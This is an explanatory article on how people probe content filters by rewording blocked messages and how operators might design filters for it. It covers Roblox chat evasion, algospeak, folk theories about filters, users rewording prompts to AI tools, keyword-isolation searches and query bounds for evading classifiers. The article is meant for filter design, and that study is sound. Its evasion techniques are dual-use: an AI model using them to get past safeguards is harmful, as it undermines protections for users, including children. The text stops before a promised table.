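# How users probe content filters by rewording blocked messages, and how to design filters for it

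## What a content filter does and what probing it means

A content filter is software that determines, before or just after someone posts a message, whether other people can see it. Games, forums, chat services and comment sections use filters because they receive far more messages than human moderators could read. Most users notice the filter only when one of their messages fails to appear, and some of them then reword the message and try again. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from about two million lines of chat on Roblox, an online gaming platform with many child users. A player asked the others whether they had a certain outside chat app, and the filter replaced the app's name with hash signs. The player typed a three-letter abbreviation, which the filter let through, and then complained about the hash signs.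 Next the player gave the first letters of the app's name and supplied the ending in two more messages, so that every letter of the name appeared in the chat but never in one word.

The player was probing the filter, which means submitting several variants in turn and using the filter's responses to find out what passes. A variant is a reworded or respelled form of a blocked term that keeps its meaning for human readers. The player probably went on after the abbreviation passed because nobody in the chat had understood it. A rule-breaking message counts as a bypass only if it passes the filter and its readers still understand it, and the player seems to have been looking for a wording that met both conditions.

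### The path of a message

Suppose a children's game forbids players to name outside chat apps, and a player types "find me on Pigeonpost" (an invented app). The filter normally checks the message only after the player sends it. Roblox's *Text filtering* guide instructs game developers to filter text after the user submits it, not character by character.

The message then usually goes through a keyword filter, which looks for listed words or patterns. If "Pigeonpost" is on the list, the filter blocks any message that contains it, without further checks. Keyword filters are fast, and an operator can always say why one of them blocked something. But they match text literally, so a crude one that searches for a short swear word will find it inside "classical", and one that searches for "Pigeonpost" will miss "find me on the bird mail app".

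That second message goes on to a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a message is to break a rule. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any message that scores at or above it. If the bird mail message scores 0.72, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks it, while one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson from its machine learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, and a threshold of 0.95 catches only the first. Some software lets through a message whose score exactly equals the threshold. Other products use coarser scales. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety describes four severity levels, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6, and suggests that operators of children's games start blocking at a lower level than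 operators of games for adults.

A filter's keyword list and its classifier's threshold together set the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it lets through. The operator can read the keyword list, but the classifier's part of the boundary isn't written down anywhere, so operators, like users, learn where it is by testing messages.

Large services use more layers than this. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a rules-based system, which the company can update within minutes in response to world events, combined with specialised models trained from a larger one. Those models do well at narrow tasks such as finding forbidden words but poorly at terms that are still changing. In March 2026 Roblox therefore added very large models. These are too slow to read everything in real time, so they judge only the cases where the specialised models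 are uncertain.

Filters also differ in what they do after the decision. A filter may release the message, block it entirely, or mask it, which means replacing the blocked text with symbols such as #### while showing the rest. Since March 2026, Roblox has also rephrased some profanity into milder words, a change that came after Kaushik and colleagues made their recordings in 2024 and 2025. In Coral, a comment system for news sites, a revised comment that scores below the threshold appears normally, while one that still scores above it waits for a human moderator. Roblox also lets developers filter a text separately for each reader, depending on age and other details, so a message can pass for an adult and fail for a child. Strictly speaking, such a filter has several boundaries.

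### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a permitted message and a false negative when it lets a rule-breaking message through. The table shows both for an invented filter that checks 1,000 messages, 50 of which break a rule.

| | Breaks a rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| Filter lets through | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
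| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the filter catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that really break a rule, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. People who compare classifiers often want a single number, and for that they use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

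For the table, this gives an F1 of 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by blocking nearly everything (high recall, very low precision) or by blocking only the most blatant message of the day.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is much less useful. The filter in the table is right 970 times out of 1,000, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 950 times. For this reason, Google advises against using accuracy when one class of messages is rare. Violations are usually rare in chat. Roblox's filter, for example, had masked something in about 4% of the lines that Kaushik and colleagues collected.

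If the operator decides that 20 wrongly blocked messages are too many and raises the threshold, the filter might block 35 messages instead of 60, 30 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 86% and recall would fall to 60%. F1 would barely change, from 73% to 71%, even though false positives would drop from 20 to 5 and false negatives would double from 10 to 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the rule is for. A filter against mild swearing should not have the same threshold as a filter against adults asking children for their addresses, and F1 alone is not enough to set either threshold.

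Real figures can be much worse than the invented ones. Kaushik and colleagues tested a language model on 2,000 conversations they had labelled by hand. The model was a screening tool for their own research, not Roblox's filter. It caught 71% of the unsafe conversations (recall), but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe (precision), for an F1 of about 44%.

All these measures count messages one at a time, so they are poorly suited to probing. If a player sends four variants of a forbidden request and the filter blocks three, its recall on those messages is a respectable 75%, but the other players have still read the request in the fourth.

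### What sets probing apart

Probing takes a series of attempts, each shaped by the result of the one before. Someone who swaps a letter for a digit out of habit, and has never seen the filter block the plain spelling, is not probing. Whether or not the disguise works, the user has learned nothing from the filter and is not trying to. Kaushik and colleagues also distinguish probing from lexical retry, in which a user restates blocked content in a new form. In one of their cases, a player tried to give a first name, saw the filter mask it, and reordered the sentence so that the name came first. The name then appeared. This was a lexical retry because the player made a single repair after a single block.

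Repairing a message and probing the filter overlap. A user whose first repair fails and who tries another has already begun a series. Kaushik and colleagues classify two cases as probing, but one of them, in which players ask about a city and then about the local time, looks more like a way around the filter than a test of it. For an operator, the useful sign of probing is that it depends on the filter's feedback, because the operator controls that feedback.

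Settled code words are a form of "algospeak", the researchers' term for language that people adapt to slip past automated moderation. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define it as language meant to be understood by its intended readers but not by the machine. They disguised twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and to varying degrees, then asked language models to detect the misinformation and restore the original words. With just one unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original correctly in only 40% of cases. Altered spellings were far less effective at preventing detection, and the model could restore most of them even in the most heavily altered sentences. The readers in this experiment were models, so the exact figures mean little for a chat room. Still, the pattern fits the player with the abbreviation, because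 a code word that hides the meaning from the filter also hides it from strangers who don't know the code.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes groups that promote eating disorders and coin new terms whenever a platform bans the old ones. Sometimes they adopt an ordinary word instead, which the platform cannot ban without also blocking everyone who uses it innocently. Someone may once have probed the filter to find such a term, but later members learn it from one another, and their messages pass at the first attempt. Because the logs show no blocks, a system that only checks for repeated attempts will miss these messages, so the operator has to learn the vocabulary.

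Auditing a filter is mechanically similar to probing it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, without access to the models inside. The services allowed between one and 25 queries a second, a pace that no one typing into a game chat can approach. The researchers also used datasets in which each text was already labeled as hateful or not, so they could calculate error rates for whole groups of messages. A user who probes, by contrast, wants one wording that works and has no reason to continue after finding it. The user also has to search in front of the message's intended recipients, at least where the filter masks messages instead of withholding them.

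### Who tries again, and why

*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of motives. The researchers held four online workshops with 18 participants: design researchers, experts on cyberbullying and online hate, volunteer moderators, and people who had sent abusive messages and regretted it. The participants designed an imaginary phone keyboard that would warn its owner while they were typing a toxic message. The researchers drew a continuum of intention from the discussions.

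People at the low end do not know that their words do harm, for instance because they repeat a coded insult without recognising it. They may well reword a blocked message in good faith, and may need several attempts if the screen doesn't show which word caused the trouble. The next group are emotionally triggered, hit back at somebody and often regret it later. Further along, some people are abusive out of boredom, for the excitement, and others play to an audience. A block can become part of the fun for both of these groups, and the participants feared that users would compete over a visible toxicity score. People at the far end are determined and organised, and some belong to coordinated campaigns. One expert imagined the reasoning behind their probing as "How far can I push the system?"

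The continuum describes intentions rather than types of people. Warner and colleagues stress that the same person can sincerely want to write more kindly and still lose their temper. Users who are not at the far end may also get round the filter. Another expert pointed out that a user who is merely tired of the warnings might send a voice note instead. All of this is informed opinion about a keyboard that did not exist. The workshops provide no estimate of how many users sit at each point, and nobody in them observed what blocked users did next.

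The continuum also leaves out people who had nothing to hide. Microsoft says its service can wrongly reject legitimate game chat, for example, and recommends that a human reviewer be able to step in. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services often treated the mere name of a group as a sign of hate speech. The services wrongly flagged replies that argued against hatred, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. People who write about their own lives in those terms will have their messages flagged more often than most, and have good reason to try another wording.

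Many cases of rewording fall between innocent and hostile. Roblox gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster and has the whole warning replaced with hash signs. The player did break the profanity rule, but the friend still needs the warning, so the obvious next step is to retype it differently. In a log that records only blocks and passes, this player looks the same as the one with the reclaimed slur and the one who wanted to name the chat app. Each has a block, a variant or two, and then a message that goes through. To tell them apart, someone has to read what the last message kept from the first. The player with the monster can drop the swear word and still warn the friend, while the player with the chat app kept the part that the rule forbids.

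## How users work out what a filter allows

Because players on Roblox chat in public, Kaushik and colleagues could watch them react to a filter without the company's help. Roblox provides no tool for downloading chat, so the researchers recorded it off the screen. In 2024 and 2025 they kept an account connected to public servers of four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP), under both the 9+ and 13+ age settings. Text-recognition software turned 336 hours of video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. When the researchers transcribed two hours of the video by hand, they found that the software had picked up about 92% of the messages and copied them with few mistakes.

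The filter had masked part or all of 88,273 messages. (The paper's figures for the four games add up to 88,723, so two digits were probably swapped.) Berry Avenue RP had the largest share of masked lines, about 6%, and Adopt Me! the smallest, about 3%. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers left out runs of one or two hash signs, which they could not reliably distinguish from ordinary text.

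To see what people did after a block, the researchers then read 12,612 messages by 94 users, each of whom had at least seven masked messages. They chose users from all four games and included some whose messages the filter masked nearly always, some often and some less often. They stopped when three users in a row had shown no technique that was new to them.

### The six techniques

The researchers sorted what they saw into six techniques. The examples in the table are invented, and most use the banned app Pigeonpost again.

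| Technique | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting over several lines | Spreads the blocked word or sentence over consecutive messages | "Pigeon", then "post" |
| Lexical retry | Says the same thing again in a different form or order | "I live at number 14", then "number fourteen" |
| Altered spelling | Respells the word by ear, or adds and drops letters, spaces or punctuation | "Pidjin post" |
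| Code word | Uses a substitute or abbreviation that readers must work out from the context | "the coo app" |
| Leetspeak | Swaps letters for digits or symbols that look or sound like them | "P1geonpost" |
| Probing | Tries several variants in turn and watches which ones pass | An abbreviation, then a description, then half the name |

Splitting a blocked word across lines was the most frequent technique in the messages reviewed. It works when a filter checks each line separately, because people reading the chat line by line can put the word back together. In one case, a player asked for the phone number of another player, who had just said they were young. The filter masked a word in the request, so the player sent that word in two pieces, and both appeared.

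People also used lexical retry to share numbers. One user sent a code in groups of digits, saw the filter mask the later groups, and spelled out the rest in words. Since the first digits had gone through, the filter may have been reacting to the length of the sequence, but neither the user nor the researchers could know for sure.

Altered spelling and leetspeak keep the look or sound of the blocked word, so a stranger can usually still read it. Code words keep neither. Every code word in the study stood for a swear word or an insult, and readers could often guess the meaning because the code word replaced only the offensive word in a familiar phrase. There is less evidence for leetspeak. The paper gives two examples, one of which does not follow a block. The digits in that example could be typing errors, or misreadings by software that sometimes read a hash sign as a 4.

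Probing describes what a user does over several messages, while the other five names on the list describe how a message differs from the blocked one. A single series can therefore contain any of the other five, as when the player with the chat app ended by splitting the app's name. An operator who uses this list to label logs should apply "probing" to a series of messages and the other labels to single messages. Those other labels can also overlap; the paper uses the same masked insult as an example of both splitting and a code word.

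The study does not show how common probing is among Roblox users. The 94 users reviewed are fewer than one in a thousand of those recorded, and the researchers chose them because the filter had masked their messages so often. They assumed that such users are more likely to evade the filter, which is plausible, but they did not review any other users in this way for comparison.

The researchers also saw only the masked messages that other players saw. When the filter had masked a whole message, they had to infer its content from what the user typed next. This works well if the user eventually gets a version through. If a player tries three variants of one word and all of them fail, the result is three rows of hash signs that look just like three unrelated blocked messages. The paper's cases are therefore mostly ones where something got through, and they provide little evidence of how often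 people try and fail.

The recording method may also have missed some retries. A line of chat stays on screen for a while, so the software deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to one another to avoid counting the same line twice. It may also have deleted some retries, since a retry that changes one letter in twenty is 95% similar to the original. The account reconnected every hour to sample different servers, so the researchers couldn't follow a player who tried again the next day. Roblox has changed its filter since then, so a wording that passed in the recordings may fail now.

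### How one user's discovery spreads

Most players don't need to test the filter themselves. A server in the four games holds between 15 and 48 players, who all read the same chat, so they immediately see any reworded message that gets through. In the other half of their study, Kaushik and colleagues manually reviewed 440 of the conversations that their screening model had flagged, and judged that the filter had let something unsafe through in 322 of them. Anyone present could have picked up a wording from those conversations without having a message blocked.

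Researchers have followed this kind of learning over years in hashtags. In 2012, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced measures against content that promoted eating disorders, after press reports about such blogs. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags, and users respelled them. People use hashtags to find one another, and a new spelling helps only once others know it, so the first person to find one that works has good reason to share it.

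Chancellor and colleagues' *Thyghgapp* (2016), named after one of the respelled tags, is the best-known study of what followed. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), the university's account of the research, posts under the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. According to the headline, the ban also made things worse, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that. People who were already in the worst state may have been the most determined to find the new tags, in which case the ban separated them from the others without making them worse. Either way, the people who most need help end up under tags that the company may not be monitoring. The team suggested leaving the original tags searchable and putting links to help organisations on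 the page that opens.

In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, a follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They also point out that a shared way of writing builds solidarity and sets a community apart from outsiders. A spelling that began as a way past the filter can become a sign of membership, so lifting the ban may not bring the old word back. Other users stopped using hashtags for this content, so a hashtag filter can't detect it.

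Algospeak has spread well beyond such groups. The word dates from about 2021, and by 2022 nearly a third of American social media users told pollsters that they used emojis or alternative phrases to get round moderation. Many of the best-known examples come from TikTok, where people write "seggs" for "sex" and call TikTok itself "the clock app". *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes how TikTok users also combine altered words with images and sound, so a filter that checks only the text may miss part of the message.

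Some journalists now use algospeak as part of their job. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, makes TikTok videos about subjects such as drug policy and extremism, and some get flagged almost immediately. Its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks to stay on the platform. The team avoids substitute words because these often belong to one language, culture or group, and Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. A closed group, by contrast, can use a code word that outsiders don't understand, and may even prefer one. An operator can therefore expect people writing for mass audiences to favour respellings, which are easier to detect, and small groups to favour code words.

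### Rules that do not exist

Anyone who copies a workaround also picks up the belief that the filter would have blocked the original word. That belief may be out of date or never have been true.

Researchers call users' own explanations of how a filter works folk theories. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a shared understanding of a system that people build from their personal knowledge. Users often have little other information. A researcher notes in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation. Some image generators refuse requests that contain certain words, and none of those in Gao and colleagues' study published its list of blocked words.

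If a filter is inconsistent, even a careful user can infer a false rule. Suppose an image generator wrongly blocks one in four harmless requests, at random. A user asks for a fox in a red scarf and is blocked, then changes "red" to "crimson" and gets the picture. The second request had a 75% chance of passing whatever the user changed, so three in four users in this position will get the picture and are likely to conclude, wrongly, that the filter blocks "red". To test this, they would have to resend the original request. It would also have a 75% chance of passing, and a single pass would show that the filter doesn't always block "red". Few people bother once they have their picture, and they have good reason not to if blocks count towards an account ban.

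Real image generators can behave a little like this. Many check the picture as well as the request, and the same request produces a different picture each time. One user whom Gao and colleagues quote had worked this out and compared the process to a game of chance.

A block may also have nothing to do with the word the user suspects. TikTok can remove a video because other users reported it, and its creator may then blame a word in the caption. Masking can also mislead users, even though it seems to show which words the filter objected to. In one of the Roblox conversations that Kaushik and colleagues classify as probing, two questions naming a city went through unmasked. A later message was partly masked, but the city in it stayed visible, so a player who concluded that the filter blocks city names would have been wrong.

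Creators on TikTok have many theories about what its filters block. Klug, Steen and Yurechko, in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed creators about why they use algospeak and examined how its use relates to their awareness of the platform's algorithms. Some creators believe in a secret list of forbidden words. Others whisper sensitive words because they suspect that software analyzes the audio, or add a caption saying that a lightly dressed body is fake. If the video stays up, they credit the caption, and hardly anyone tests this by posting the same video without it. Other creators discuss the same subjects in plain words and have no trouble. TikTok has said that such fears are misplaced.

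Creators' theories about suppression have some basis, because TikTok did in the past limit the visibility of videos by disabled, fat and LGBTQ+ users who had broken no rule. According to the University of Illinois interview, people of all backgrounds censor their own language on TikTok, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. An operator who dismisses their theories may be ignoring the best available reports of false positives.

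Users' mistaken beliefs about the rules also distort the operator's figures. If users avoid a permitted word because they think it is banned, the filter can't wrongly block messages containing it, so the logs show no false positives for that word. The filter then looks more precise than it would if people wrote normally.

### Rewording requests to AI tools

Users of generative AI tools, which produce text or images from a written request (a prompt), also often search for a wording that passes. Unlike players in a game chat, they usually work alone. A reworded prompt only has to get past the filter and still produce what the user wants, so it can be long, roundabout or absurd.

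In late 2024, Gao and colleagues collected the published policies of 14 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. All 14 forbid users from getting around the restrictions. Only five clearly describe how to appeal, and most of those appeals are for restricted accounts, not blocked requests. One image generator, DreamStudio, blurred pictures that might be inappropriate and advised unhappy users to try a different prompt. Rewording is therefore the only practical remedy for someone whose harmless request is blocked, but the policies don't make clear how much rewording is allowed.

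To study users' experiences, the researchers read 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about blocked creative work on six of the tools. Users complained that filters refused ordinary words with double meanings, such as "headshot" in a request for a portrait. Another user failed to get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman, but succeeded with two other comic-book heroes. A third suspected that ChatGPT was stricter with people who had often tried to break it, because it refused the user's friends but allowed most of the user's own attempts. Any of these theories could be right, but the posts contain no test that would distinguish them from chance.

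Asking a chatbot why a message was blocked can mislead the user. The chatbot may not have access to a separate filter's decision, in which case it will invent a reason from the prompt. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported nonsensical explanations. An invented reason is worse than none because it sounds official and leads the user to change the wrong thing.

One ChatGPT user described having to redo a message ten times to find the exact words that triggered the filter, and complained that this left few messages for the actual work. This is probing, and it would look like an attack in the logs, but nothing in the complaint suggests a forbidden purpose. Another user, after too many warnings "for nothing", began to fear that each new idea would bring another warning, and eventually stopped using the tool. In the logs, this user would look like a satisfied customer who no longer needed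 it.

These posts come from people who were aggrieved or interested enough to write on Reddit, and Gao and colleagues could not check that every blocked request was as innocent as its author said. The posts also include examples, from all six tools, of filters working as intended by blocking requests for things such as pornography, scams and hate speech.

De Groote and Riccio (2026) observed legitimate rewording in an experiment, reported in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked ten artists to think of a person or scene that an image generator would probably misrepresent, stereotype or censor, and then to create it with Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist could generate up to ten images and spoke their thoughts aloud while working. The tool started every picture afresh, so the artists could influence the result only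 by changing the words. Nearly all worked by trial and error.

The artists mostly had to work round stereotyped output rather than blocks, so the experiment is better evidence of how people search for wording than of how they react to a filter. One artist wanted a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and kept getting cartoon-like pictures. She replaced the word "kimono" with a description of a traditional Japanese costume and got a realistic image, but the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese to her. A blocked user faces the same trade-off, because the wording that passes may no longer mean quite what the user wanted to say. Another artist feared that the word "prophet" would produce a disrespectful caricature, so he avoided it from the start and never found out whether it would have caused any trouble.

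A third case shows how hard it is to learn a rule from so few attempts. The artist wanted a picture of a gay man with his clothes on, but the model kept producing muscular men without shirts, even when the prompt said "fully clothed". A prompt that placed the man in the mountains worked. De Groote and Riccio credit the mountains, but the same prompt also mentioned winter and Japan and called the man feminine. Any of these changes, or luck, could have made the difference. A user who gets through a filter after changing five things at once also can't tell which one worked, and will probably keep all five changes next time.

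### What people do after a block

Interviews and forum posts show how people search for wording that a filter allows, but not how many people do this. Counting them requires logs, and the larger log studies measure something slightly different.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) draws on WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of recorded conversations with chatbots. The researchers sampled about a thousand turns from each of six groups, sorted by collection and by whether the user's feedback was negative, positive or neither, and looked for refusals among the model's answers. Users tended to complain about poor answers more than about refusals, although the researchers had expected that refusals might explain much of the negative feedback. When they read examples of praise, the researchers also noticed that users tended to praise the model for carrying out a request it should have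 refused. An operator should therefore not take a lack of complaints as a sign that few people run into the filter. These findings do not show what else users did after a refusal.

The largest recent study of behaviour after moderation covers Reddit, a site made up of many separately run forums. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,795,036 cases from January 2021 to December 2025 in which a moderator or bot removed something and posted an explanation naming the user. The cases involved 9,285,410 users, who had an average of about 1.3 removals each. At least three quarters of the users had no further removal in the period that followed.

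That sounds encouraging, and Zhou and colleagues do count most such users as compliant. Their definition deserves a closer look, however. They first estimate how likely it is that a user is censoring themselves, which they infer from an unusually steep fall in posting. Then they estimate how likely it is that the user is resisting, from the share of later posts that moderators also removed:

removal rate = further removals / (later posts + further removals)

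The dividing line for resistance lies at a rate of one half. Compliance is whatever remains:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Suppose a moderator removes a user's post, and the user tries two variants that moderators also remove and a third that stays up. The user then makes 17 more posts that nobody objects to. Moderators have removed two of the 20 posts made since the first removal, a rate of 0.1. Because this is far below one half and the user hasn't gone quiet, the formula counts a successful prober as compliant. Someone who found a working variant at the first attempt would have a rate of zero, the same as someone who read the rule and followed it.

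Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss earlier research, where it was also unclear whether people who kept posting after an explanation had accepted the rule or found a way round it. Their own measures don't show which happened either, because they count posts and removals without comparing what the posts said. The Reddit removals in this study came with an explanation, often some time after posting, whereas a player using a game's live chat sees hash signs within a moment and can try again before the conversation has moved on. The three-quarters figure is therefore a poor guide to how many players will stop after one block. To find that out, an operator would have to compare each blocked message with the same user's next few messages, including the ones that passed.

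## How much each block or pass reveals

Every message a user sends after a block also tests the filter. The filter takes a message and returns a result, in the simplest case either "block" or "pass". Users can't see the keyword list or the classifier, but they can choose the messages and see the results. How much they learn depends on how many tests they make and how much each result reveals, and an operator can estimate both.

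### Finding one blocked word

Suppose a player types a harmless message of 16 words: "Did anyone see the funny bird video my sister sent through Pigeonpost after school on Friday". The filter blocks it without giving a reason. Exactly one of the words is on the keyword list. Finding it by sending the words one at a time could take 15 tests, but sending half of the remaining suspect words each time takes four.

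| Test | Words sent | Result | Where the blocked word must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did anyone see the funny bird video my | Pass | Words 9 to 16 |
| 2 | sister sent through Pigeonpost | Block | Words 9 to 12 |
| 3 | sister sent | Pass | Words 11 and 12 |
| 4 | through | Pass | Word 12, "Pigeonpost" |

Each result halves the number of candidates, so k results can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. Finding the blocked word in a 16-word message takes four tests, and a 32-word message would need only one more. A yes-or-no result carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so finding the word among 16 takes four bits. A filter that masks the word reveals all four bits at once, because the player sees hash signs where "Pigeonpost" should be.

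Most results in ordinary chat carry much less than a bit. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so expected results reveal little. If a filter reacts to about 4% of lines, as Roblox's did, a pass is worth about 0.06 bits and a block about 4.6 to a user who can predict results only from that rate. Halving is efficient because the user picks tests whose results are hard to predict.

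Few players would test this systematically, and fragments such as "sister sent" look odd to everyone else in the chat. Few would need to, because a player who has just named an outside app will suspect the app's name much more than the word "Friday", and may need only one test.

### When words trigger a block together

Some keyword filters block a message only if it contains several listed words. Suppose the filter allows "Pigeonpost" and "video" separately but blocks any message that contains both. Halving the message fails here because "video" (word 7) is in the first half and "Pigeonpost" (word 12) is in the second, so each half passes.

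Sixteen words form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Six yes-or-no results can distinguish only 64 possibilities and seven can distinguish 128, so no method is guaranteed to find the pair that caused the block in fewer than seven tests. If the user doesn't know whether one word or two caused the block, there are 120 + 16 = 136 possibilities, and the minimum rises to eight tests.

A user can come close to the minimum by shortening the message only from the end. The shortest opening that the filter still blocks ends at "Pigeonpost", so that word must be one of the two. The user then keeps "Pigeonpost" and searches the words before it in the same way to find the other word. Each search takes at most four tests, so the user needs at most eight in total.

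The Chinese chat service WeChat blocks messages that contain every part of a listed keyword combination, in any order. To find these combinations, censorship researchers send the text of news articles over WeChat and, when the filter blocks one, send altered copies until they have isolated the keywords that triggered the block. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, found flaws in the older method and designed one that needs on average 10.3% as many messages. This reduction mattered because WeChat had made accounts harder to register, which made tests more expensive.

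*Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) describes how the method first removes the second half of the text. If the filter still blocks the rest, the method tries removing the last three quarters; if not, it tries removing only the last quarter. It continues until it finds the last character of a keyword. In a text of 1,000 characters, this takes about ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. The method then finds the keyword's first character and tests the keyword alone. If the keyword passes, the rule must have another part, so the method searches the earlier text until the parts it has found are enough to cause a block. The published code, *censored keyword isolation*, needs only a true-or-false result from the filter for each test.

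Isolating the exact keyword also prevents wrong guesses about why a search was blocked. In 2022, a journalist discovered that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, censored searches for "potato". According to Knockel and colleagues, Weibo censored the word because it contains "pot", a slang term for marijuana. The obvious but mistaken explanation was that the censorship concerned Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato" and who had just had a heated public exchange with Xi Jinping.

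The method assumes that the filter uses fixed keyword rules, that the same text always gets the same result, and that deleting text never makes a new rule apply. The last assumption failed for a large Chinese email service that Knockel and Ruan (2021) tested in *Measuring QQMail’s automated email censorship in China*. Many of the service's 173 known keyword combinations had exceptions, which are other words whose presence switches off the block. If the method deleted an exception partway through, another rule could start to apply, and the final answer might include words that had nothing to do with the block. The researchers solved this by running the method again on its own output until the output stopped changing, so the exceptions required extra tests but did not keep the list hidden.

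Classifiers are a bigger problem for the method. In the earlier example, "find me on the bird mail app" scored 0.72 against a threshold of 0.7. Deleting almost any word might bring the score below 0.7, so it makes little sense to ask which word caused the block. The method would still return a blocked fragment, but deleting the words in another order might produce a different one. If the classifier also reads the earlier conversation, the same fragment can get through in one chat and be blocked in another. Knockel and colleagues had not seen machine learning used for real-time political censorship, and designed their tests for keyword rules.

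### How many tests it takes to get past a classifier

The best-known theoretical result on probing classifiers concerns the linear kind, which many spam filters used at the time. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message a weight and blocks the message if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold T:

w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn > T

If the features are words, x1 is 1 when the message contains the first word on the list and 0 when it does not. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and who can test any others. Each change to the ideal sales pitch makes it worse for the spammer, who wants the least-worsened message that passes and does not need to know the rest of the boundary between blocked and passing messages.

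A filter is easier to work out when its features, such as the share of capital letters, vary continuously. The spammer changes the blocked message into the permitted one, one feature at a time, until the result flips, then repeatedly halves the last change to get very close to the boundary. From there, how far each other feature must move to flip the result shows its weight. Lowd and Meek proved that this method approximates all the weights, as precisely as the spammer likes, in a polynomial number of tests, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

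A word is either present or absent, so a spammer can't approach the boundary gradually in this way. Lowd and Meek showed that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the result is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of words grows. The spammer can still get a good message through by starting from the permitted message and reducing its differences from the sales pitch. Each step undoes one difference or replaces two with one, and the spammer keeps the step if the message still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice as many changes from the sales pitch as the minimum needed to pass. A spammer can therefore bypass the filter even if the operator keeps most of the boundary secret.

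A polynomial number of tests can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran 1,000 searches for each combination of filter and word list. With 1,000 words to choose from, the median search took between 9,000 and 25,000 tests. With 23,000 words, it took 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a first word that mattered, which were 16% or 28% of the total, depending on the filter. Successful searches usually found a message that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum.

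A player who sent a test every ten seconds without a break would need 25 hours to send 9,000. A program sending 25 tests a second, the fastest rate in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, would need six minutes. So the result is more worrying for a service that programs can query than for a game chat. But Lowd and Meek designed their searches to be easy to analyse, and they point out that knowledge of the subject can greatly reduce the number of tests. A person who knows the language starts with plausible variants instead of a dictionary.

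*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to filters whose blocked or permitted messages form a convex region, one without dents or holes. It also showed that a user can find a passing message that differs nearly as little as possible from the blocked one in only polynomially many tests, without reconstructing the boundary.

Both results assume that the tester knows the features, can set them freely, and faces a filter that doesn't change. A classifier that reads the conversation breaks these assumptions. Its input includes other people's messages, which the tester does not control, and its boundary is unlikely to be straight or convex. The proofs no longer apply, but the filter may still be easy to probe. Lowd and Meek's example of a hard case is a filter that permits only two messages. A tester who knows one of them can find the other only by luck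 or an enormous search. The closest practical case is a children's chat that offers a few prewritten phrases. Ordinary filters let nearly everything through, so users have far more passing messages to find.

Frequent changes to a filter make old knowledge of it less useful. Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020), in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, found 531 keyword combinations that WeChat blocked around the 2017 Communist Party congress. About a year later, 75.7% of them no longer triggered a block. These rules probably expired sooner than most because they concerned a single event. Lowd and Meek left open how well their method would work against a filter that is often retrained. But a player who wants to name one app this evening has little need for knowledge that lasts a year.

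### What each kind of response discloses

The table ranks filter responses to a forbidden message by the most information each can carry. It assumes a 16-word message with at most one blocked word, a service with seven rules, and a score with two decimal places.

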